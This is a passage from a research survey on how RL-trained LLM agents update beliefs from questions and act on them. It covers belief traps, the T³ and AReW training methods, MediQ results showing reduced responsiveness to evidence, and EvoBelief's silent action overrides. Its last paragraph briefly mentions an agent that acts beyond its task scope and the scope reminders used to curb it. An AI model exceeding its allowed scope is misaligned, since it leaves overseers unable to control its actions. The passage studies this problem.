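Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth, and grows as the truth seems less likely to it. If update errors grow quickly enough with Ψ, the agent can reach a point, called a belief trap, from which it no longer makes progress on average.

A trap also distorts training. Suppose a good question raises the agent's belief in the truth from 0.25 to 0.40, and ten useless questions then lower it by 0.03 each. If the critic's prediction of reward equals this belief and the calculation doesn't discount later steps, the good question's estimated advantage before the final reward is

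0.15 − 10 × 0.03 = −0.15

Training therefore makes the good question less likely. If the calculation stops before the useless questions, the advantage is +0.15.

Their method, T³, cuts off training attempts in this way:

1. Keep track of which answers are still possible, or use a simpler sign of progress.
2. Measure how much each turn narrows the possibilities.
3. If progress stays at or below a minimum for k turns in a row, end the attempt.
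4. Train with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm on what came before.

For example, an agent might narrow 100 possible answers to 40 and then to 12, but then ask three questions that rule out nothing. With k = 3, T³ would end the attempt after the third of these questions. In practice, signs of stalled progress as simple as repeated questions worked well. On five tasks, T³ improved final performance by up to 30 points and cut the number of tokens by up to 34%.

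A false alarm here means ending an attempt that was still making progress. Zou and colleagues calculate how large k must be to keep false alarms rare. If typical progress is 0.5 above the minimum and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, keeping the risk below 5% over a stretch of k turns requires k = 6. The calculation assumes that an agent outside a trap makes progress on every turn. This assumption suits puzzles with reliable answers, but in the tiger problem a false reading sets back even a perfect agent.

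T³ also gives the agent fewer chances to learn to escape a long stall, because training ends the attempt first. T³ doesn't stop the trained agent from entering a trap. The main results are overall scores that don't separate true answers from false ones, so they don't show whether the agent learned when to doubt an answer.

In a later paper, *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make an agent less responsive to evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MediQ, a task in which the agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The model's score rose from 41 to 61, but a measure of how closely it kept to its initial judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8.

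The researchers then replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's score by 10.8 points and the trained model's by 5.5. Reinforcement learning had improved the agent's results but made it rely less on the patient's answers.

This is better evidence than the ALFWorld comparison that reinforcement learning can strengthen belief inertia, because it follows the same model before and after training. Some of the change may still be reasonable. The agent's first judgement may have become more accurate, and if its questions became less informative, the answers gave it less reason to change its mind.

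Zou and colleagues suggest that asking poor questions and failing to use the answers reinforce each other. An agent that doesn't use answers earns little reward for asking good questions, and one that asks poor questions gets little practice in using answers. To test the first effect, they kept the questions the same but used a stronger method to update the beliefs. Reward then depended more closely on how informative the questions were.

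The remedy, AReW, marks individual steps as positive or negative based, for instance, on whether a question led the patient to reveal anything new. Training then shifts credit within each attempt from the negative steps to the positive ones, without changing the reward for the outcome. If every step in a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.6, for example, a useful question might move up to −0.4 and a wasted one down to −0.8.

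AReW improved final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks, and it still worked when some of the judgements were wrong. However, this doesn't test how the agent handles false observations. If a patient gives a new but false answer, the question still counts as informative, so this judgement alone wouldn't teach the agent to be sceptical.

### Acting on the revised belief

Fewer trials isolate the last step, from belief to action. One variation of EvoBelief learned and tested rules as usual but never carried out the plans based on them. Its success rate on the two harder MiniGrid tasks was 57%, compared with 70% for the full system. Much of the benefit therefore came from the experiments, which often brought the agent closer to its goal, but acting on the learned rules also helped.

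EvoBelief makes an agent's actions follow its beliefs more closely by letting a program override the language model. If an established rule predicts that the model's proposed action will fail, the program can substitute another without notifying the model. Across four ALFWorld runs, rules changed 1,115 decisions, and the next observation fully confirmed the predicted effect in 907 of them. Most of the rest were inconclusive, and the game rejected the action in only nine. The observations in these runs were accurate, but a rule established by false evidence could just as easily make the program override a correct action.

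The Belief-State Engine supplies correct probabilities but leaves the choice of action to the language model. Those probabilities helped when there were two possible states, but there is no sign that they raised the score in a larger problem. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on a simulated network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. Scans missed 15% of vulnerable computers and wrongly flagged 10% of secure ones, and the engine was again given these rates. GPT-4o averaged −2.8 points with the engine's probabilities and 7.9 with its own written description of its belief, a difference that could easily be chance.

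Developers can also try to change the agent's actions directly. In its reconstruction, Anthropic tried an option to abort the task, extra training on when to stop, and scope reminders, which soon lost their effect. Such measures can prevent harm even when the agent's belief stays wrong, but they depend on someone foreseeing which actions would be dangerous.
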